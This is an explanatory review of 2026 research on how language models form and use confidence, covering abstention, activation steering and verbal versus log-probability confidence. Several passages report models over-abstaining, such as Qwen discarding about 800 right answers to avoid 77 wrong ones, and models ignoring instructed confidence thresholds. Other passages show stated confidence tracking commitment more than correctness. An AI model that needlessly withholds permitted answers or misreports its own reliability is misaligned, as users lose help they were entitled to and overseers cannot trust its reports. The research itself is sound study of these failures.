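The less confident Gemma was at first, the more often it changed its answer. This does not show that the model uses its confidence, because a third factor could cause both. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues investigated whether language models use their confidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence. Kumaran designed the study, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, with advice from the other four authors. They studied abstention, or declining to answer, much as psychologists study animals by letting them skip a trial when unsure.

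In the first of four phases, models had to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers measured the models' confidence. In the second, the models were given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, the researchers warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

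GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. It answered 69.1 per cent of the rest correctly, a modest rise from 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. Per thousand questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. Its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for a much larger gain in accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.75 on these questions compared with 0.90 on those used for calibration.

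Confidence from the first phase nevertheless predicted when GPT-4o would abstain in the second. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent, which the paper calls its implicit threshold. The cautious prompt probably raised this figure. Confidence had about ten times the effect of each rival predictor: the difficulty of the question, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and features of the question's wording and topic. But confidence was still a weak predictor, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. All the predictors together scored 0.139.

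### Changing confidence from inside

The third phase used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to see what the pattern causes. This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it was free to abstain. For half of them, its confidence in the best answer was far above its confidence in abstaining, and for the other half the gap was small. They averaged the activity at the last token of the prompt for each half, then subtracted the small-gap average from the large-gap average to get a pattern for high confidence. Reversing it gave a pattern for low confidence.

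The team then added a small amount of one pattern or the other while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Without this steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest towards high confidence cut it to 7.0 per cent. Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2 per cent at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7 per cent at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if Gemma was now answering questions it would otherwise have skipped.

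A mediation analysis, which estimates how much each of several routes contributes to an effect, attributed 67.1 per cent of the change to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. Another 26.2 per cent came from a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The team concluded that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely intact.

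This evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers built the pattern from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may partly represent an inclination to abstain rather than doubt about the answer. The mediation analysis has a similar problem. Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, and the measured shift in confidence included the probability of abstaining, so that shift was almost bound to account for much of the change in abstention. Taking the pattern from the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain, would have made a cleaner test. The experiment does establish that a signal present inside the model before it answers controls whether it abstains.

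### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to rate their confidence silently from 0 to 100 and to abstain if it was below a stated threshold. Both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence affected what it did. For GPT-4o, leaving out a small term for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

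At 80 per cent confidence, GPT-4o's point of indifference, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 46 per cent (144 − 97.6). A model that followed the instruction exactly would answer at that confidence under any threshold below 80. Under a threshold of 60, GPT-4o had about a 61 per cent probability of abstaining, according to the fitted rule. Even at 100 per cent confidence, its point of indifference was about 82 per cent.

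| Model | Abstained when free to | Implicit threshold | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

Only DeepSeek came close to following the instruction as written, and its behaviour was erratic around the threshold. So a developer who tells a model to answer only above 60 per cent confidence can't assume that it will apply that threshold. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because the prompt asked the model to rate its own confidence silently, whereas the equation uses confidence calculated from log probabilities.

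Abstention also depended on the prompt. The instructions used for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They left out a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions in the second phase. The results show how models abstain once a prompt gets them to do so, but are weaker evidence of how readily they abstain in ordinary use.

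### Is this metacognition?

Metacognition means assessing one's own cognitive performance and using that assessment to guide behaviour. The abstention paper describes its results as consistent with metacognitive control. In December 2024, Pawitan and Holmes had concluded in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that the models of the time had no "internally coherent sense of confidence". On a test of formal fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100 but got at most about 70 per cent right. When asked to think again, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 abandoned so many right answers that their accuracy fell.

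Those findings are compatible with the later ones. A request to think again suggests that the answer was wrong, and the change-of-mind study found that models overreact to opposition. A model may report its confidence inaccurately but still have an internal signal that affects what it does.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested for such a signal without asking models to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's score. Many recent models were more likely to pass the teammate questions they had previously got wrong, but the correlation was weak, never exceeding 0.3 after Ackerman controlled for superficial signs of difficulty. It reached nearly 0.5 when he used the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities instead of correctness. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised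 the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

Ackerman also asked models how many college-educated people would know each answer. Combined with other features of the question, these estimates often predicted delegation as well as the model's own uncertainty did. The abstention study controlled for how often GPT-4o got a question right but not for how hard the question looked, so some abstentions could reflect a judgement that the question is obscure rather than an assessment of the model's own answer.

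Servajean and Servajean raised a problem of measurement. AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks, even if a model is no better at judging itself. They borrowed a remedy from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from bias. For a task with two possible responses, ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that labels 84 per cent of positive sentences as positive, and 16 per cent of negative ones, has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect judge of its own answers would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If it is 1.4, the ratio of the two is 0.7, which means that the ratings used only part of the available information.

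Across three simple language tasks, Servajean and Servajean found ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. When told that one kind of mistake was risky, the models usually became less likely to give the answer that risked it, which supports the claim that models can adjust a decision rule in response to instructions. Servajean and Servajean made no claim about whether the models genuinely monitor themselves, because for managing risk they cared only whether the ratings were reliable. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that models with better self-assessment, on a related measure, gained more accuracy from abstaining when confidence was low, though their final accuracy still depended mainly on their initial accuracy.

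Kumaran and colleagues also claimed that models may evaluate their answers separately from producing them. First-order accounts of human confidence derive it from the same signal that made the decision, while second-order accounts, such as one that Fleming and Daw published in 2017, propose that a partly separate process evaluates the decision. To measure verbal confidence, the team showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for log-probability confidence.

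Two noisy measures of a single signal could each improve a prediction in this way, so the result alone does not require a second process. The team's recordings from Gemma 3 27B are more informative because activity just before the answer predicted parts of each confidence measure that the other measure did not. This suggests that the measures differ by more than noise. The team acknowledges that the finding fits a second-order account but does not establish one. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran later argued that verbal confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

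The same recordings also predicted the variation in abstention that the two confidence measures together left unexplained, with an AUROC of 0.77. Difficulty, topic and the full spread of answer probabilities did not account for this result, and the team could not identify the extra information.

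## What a model's confidence measures, 2026

The studies of changed answers and abstention did not establish what a model's confidence represents. Kumaran addressed that question in four papers between March and July 2026, three as first author and one as sole author. The papers draw on a theory of human confidence that Nathaniel Daw, one of his co-authors, had published with Stephen Fleming.

### First-order and second-order accounts

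Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider someone judging whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The person's internal evidence is a noisy number, positive for right and negative for left, and its sign decides the choice. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same number and grows with its distance from zero. Confidence in a two-way choice can never fall below 50 per cent, because evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the choice. A first-order observer can therefore be unsure but cannot conclude that it has made a mistake. People often recognise their own mistakes, for example when they notice that they have pressed the wrong key.

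In a second-order account, confidence rests on a second sample of evidence, related to the first but not identical. The person combines it with the choice already made, much as one would judge somebody else's choice:

confidence = P(choice is correct | second sample, choice)

The calculation also uses the person's beliefs about how noisy the two samples are and how closely they are correlated. If the samples always coincide, the account reduces to the first-order one. Otherwise, the second sample may favour the rejected option, and confidence can drop below 50 per cent. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, in which a person can detect errors because evidence keeps arriving after the choice.

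Only the second-order account predicts that people learn something from their own choice. If they do, confidence ratings made after choosing should separate right from wrong answers better than ratings made before, and should be lower overall. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports better separation in two experiments with people, but lower confidence in only one of them.

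In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens, because the model uses it to select the answer. Verbal confidence is first-order if it merely reports that probability, but closer to second-order if it depends on further evaluation of the finished answer.

### When a model forms its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or form it while finishing the answer and store it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence ratings. A language model's activity at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so at the line break the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating.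 If activity there controls the rating, the model has started to evaluate the answer before it processes the request.

The team first used activation steering, with a pattern taken from the difference between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern could not just reflect correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the model's later confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect there was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 layers, while at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the rating, it was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word.

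To check whether the line break held confidence in the answer or information about its content, the team replaced the activity there with activity from a different question. Ratings fell when a high-confidence question received activity from a low-confidence one, and rose in the reverse case. These shifts exceeded the disruption caused by swapping activity between questions with similar ratings.

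The researchers then blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token uses information from another, between chosen parts of a shorter prompt. When the last token could not attend to the question and answer, about 10 per cent of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When it could not attend to the line break, about 21 per cent changed. When the line break could not attend to the answer, about 20 per cent changed, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. This suggests that confidence information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

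The line break is not the only route. With the full ten-rating prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the last token had no effect. When the line break was the only later token that could read the answer, 40 per cent of ratings still changed. The prompt also began by announcing an answer the model had given earlier, which may have encouraged the model to review it. The results are good evidence that Gemma stores confidence before the request, but weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary conversation.

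The team used the stored signal to predict verbal confidence, to find out what the signal contained. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10 per cent of the variance, and activity at the line break explained a further 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that verbal confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation" and not just how easily the model produced the answer. The figures show that verbal confidence contains something more than token probability, but not that the addition is accurate. In the same data, average token probability separated right from wrong answers better than the verbal ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

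In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (April 2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested whether the stored signal also helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence, then judged whether each answer was right and answered again. It accepted 98 per cent of its right answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent on the first attempt to 79.2 per cent on the second. Adding the confidence ratings to token probability raised the AUROC for predicting Gemma's verdicts from 0.668 to 0.832. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, activity at the line break weakly predicted which new answers would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614, while confidence ratings and token probabilities did no better than chance. Removing that activity alone did not impair error detection, apparently because the last token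 of the answer carried the same information.

Kumaran and colleagues say that these results rule out a first-order account, because a first-order system can never conclude that its answer is wrong. That is true when there are only two options, but a trivia question has many possible answers, and the most probable one might have a probability of only 20 per cent. A first-order system could then correctly judge that its answer was probably wrong, even though it had no better one. The stronger evidence against a first-order account is that verbal confidence predicted the verdicts on wrong answers, while token probability did not.

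### Confidence as readiness to commit

The March and April papers left unclear whether the extra content of verbal confidence concerns the truth of an answer. In June, Kumaran tested this by comparing how well confidence predicts whether an answer is correct with how well it predicts whether the model will stand by that answer. In the first stage, a model answered a question and, in a separate prompt, rated its confidence. In the second, it saw the question and its answer again and either committed the answer to a fictitious user or abstained. The first stage did not mention abstaining.

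He tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B again, now with its reasoning switched on. The questions ranged from factual multiple choice to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with free-form answers. For each combination he calculated

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

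Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, the average gap for verbal confidence was +0.16. For log-probability confidence in the non-reasoning models, it was +0.015, indistinguishable from zero. In those models, verbal confidence also predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for log-probability confidence.

A gap alone does not show that verbal confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model abstained whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 60 per cent, that estimate would predict abstention perfectly, even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed from each confidence measure the part the other could predict, and tested what was left. The table gives the median AUROCs for the non-reasoning models, using the ten-class ratings.

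| What was left of | Predicting abstention | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Log-probability confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part found only in verbal confidence predicted what the model would do, but not whether it was right. Kumaran concluded that verbal confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit.

Recordings from Gemma 4 supported the same conclusion. Activity just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. The two predictions relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 with the part of the verbal-confidence pattern not shared with log-probability confidence. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention more than steering towards high confidence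 reduced it, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway.

The comparison between 0.94 and 0.66 is uneven because the decision comes from the same model that produced the activity, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model may not know. The residual test also has a gap, because Gemma and the other models reread the same question and answer before rating and before deciding. If a model wrongly came to doubt a correct answer, that mistake would lower its rating and make it abstain. The residual verbal confidence would then predict the decision but not the truth, even though the rating was the model's best estimate of correctness. The experiments do not separate a readiness to commit from a mistaken opinion about the answer. Kumaran does not deny that verbal confidence is a form of confidence, or that it carries some information about correctness.

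The June results agree with the March account of timing, since both papers locate the signal just after the answer. They revise the claim about how good the self-evaluation is. Verbal confidence still looks like a product of self-evaluation, but there is little reason to call it sophisticated if the part that token probabilities miss does not predict whether the answer is correct. The revision may be smaller for open-ended questions. Gemma's ratings had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.74 on the trivia questions of March and April, well above most of the June figures for multiple choice. In the reasoning models, verbal confidence also predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. His explanation is that log-probability confidence is hard to measure after a long chain of reasoning, when the probability of the final answer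 is often close to 1.

### Evidence, noise and the folded X

Log-probability confidence came out of the June study as the better guide to truth, at least in non-reasoning models. That does not establish what it represents. It might be an arbitrary preference that happens to be higher for right answers. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, compared it with statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience that defines confidence as the probability of being correct given one's internal evidence. The theory starts from

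d = stimulus + noise

In one task, a model compares two grey patches and selects the one with the higher contrast. The stimulus is the true difference in contrast, which is positive if the right-hand patch has the higher contrast. The internal evidence, d, is that difference plus noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines how likely the choice is to be correct.

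Researchers cannot observe d, so the team asked whether the difference between the logits of the two answers behaves like it. They looked for four behavioural signatures:

1. The model chooses an option more often as the stimulus favours it more.
2. The logit difference changes steadily with the stimulus, in the same direction.
3. Among equally difficult trials, answers with a larger logit difference are more often correct.
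4. As the task gets easier, the logit difference grows for right answers and shrinks for wrong ones.

The fourth is called the folded X, after the shape of the two lines on a graph. Confidence in errors falls as a task gets easier. When the true difference is small, a moderate amount of noise can carry d well past zero on the wrong side. When the difference is large, noise has to cancel all of it before an error can happen, so in most errors d ends up only slightly past zero. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are as follows.

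| Stimulus | Share of errors | Distance of d from zero when right | Distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

A language model produces the same logits for the same image, so it has no noise of this kind. The team instead made many images with the same difference in contrast but different random textures. Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures when judging contrast, the sizes of two circles, and whether a shape was round or angular. In the contrast task, the slope of the logit difference against stimulus strength was +8.08 for right answers and −1.11 for wrong ones. Two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results on the tasks the team analysed for them, except that Gemma 3 12B's line for errors on the contrast task was flat.

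The pattern also appeared when the evidence came from memory. Qwen judged which city had more people in each of 50,000 pairs, and was right 61.8 per cent of the time. The logit difference rose with the true population ratio for right answers (+0.304) and fell for wrong ones (−0.145). This is the form the theory predicts, but the logit difference had an AUROC for correctness of only 0.59, so it was of little use for spotting wrong answers.

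In an abstention test on the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues told Qwen to withhold any answer with less than a 60 per cent chance of being correct. Qwen withheld 87.7 per cent of its answers, and accuracy on the rest was 99.95 per cent, up from 92.2 per cent overall. The team calls this near-optimal because Qwen's decisions matched, in 91.6 per cent of cases, a rule of withholding the answers with the smallest logit differences. But two policies that each withheld that many answers at random would agree about 78 per cent of the time. Qwen was good at choosing which answers to keep, but it was much too cautious and did not apply the 60 per cent threshold. Of the answers it withheld, 91.2 per cent were right, so out of every 1,000 answers it discarded about 800 right ones to avoid 77 wrong ones.

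### When the pattern does not appear

The folded X did not appear in a harder visual task, in which Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about computer-generated scenes blurred to varying degrees, such as whether two groups of objects were equal in number. At the same level of blur, correct answers still tended to have larger logit differences than wrong ones. But as the images became clearer, the logit difference for wrong answers stayed roughly flat in three of four analyses and rose in the fourth.

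Kumaran and colleagues argue that this does not count against the theory. A difference in contrast favours one answer, whereas blur only removes information. The theory predicts a folded X when researchers know what evidence the model uses and how the stimulus affects it, but here they know neither. The model might also use information that they did not measure.

Earlier work on people supports this defence. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver trying to see a traffic light in heavy rain. The driver can also see the rain, and should be less confident because of it. Their simulations show that if an observer can tell how hard each trial is, ideal confidence can rise for both wrong and right answers as the task gets easier. A model that can detect blur might therefore show no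 folded X even with ideal confidence.

The same research weakens the positive results. Rausch and Zehetleitner warn against inferring how confidence works from the folded X alone, because several other models produce it. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, all seven candidate strategies for human confidence, including simple ones such as comparing the two strongest responses, predicted lower confidence in errors on the easier task. Fleming and Daw had shown that first-order and second-order accounts both predict the pattern. Kumaran's team can therefore reasonably excuse the pattern's absence in the blurred scenes, but its presence elsewhere only modestly supports the theory. The excuse does not apply to Gemma 3's flat line in the contrast task, where the researchers had specified the evidence themselves. They treat that result as neutral.

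For complex scenes, a fair test would require researchers to state in advance what evidence the model uses, derive the expected pattern for errors, and count a different pattern as a failure. For simple tasks, the team proposes varying the strength of the evidence separately from its reliability. If the logit difference represents a probability of being correct, a given value should correspond to the same accuracy whether the evidence is reliable or not. If it represents raw evidence, accuracy at that value should fall as reliability falls. The 2026 experiments varied strength and reliability together, so their results could not distinguish between these possibilities.

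### Whether to trust stated confidence

Most users see only a model's stated confidence. High stated confidence is weak evidence that an answer is right and stronger evidence that the model won't change it. Asking the model whether to keep its answer adds little, because the same internal signal seems to influence both replies.

Independent researchers reached similar conclusions in 2026. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence were unrelated in three open models. Asking a model to reason and state its confidence at the same time made its calibration worse. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the components that produce stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency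 into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, GPT-4's confidence separated right from wrong answers less consistently than people's did, though people did not show a perfect folded X either.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites more favourable evidence from a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, in which models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their own probabilities, although still too high. This need not conflict with Kumaran's results, which concern discrimination, not calibration.

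When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, developers who can read its logits can use them to measure its confidence better than its own statements do. For reasoning models, stated confidence may be the best signal available, but developers would need to test it on the kinds of questions their users ask. Kumaran suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious without tying that caution to correctness, but he did not test this. Miao and Ungar read a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steered its stated confidence to match, which substantially improved calibration.
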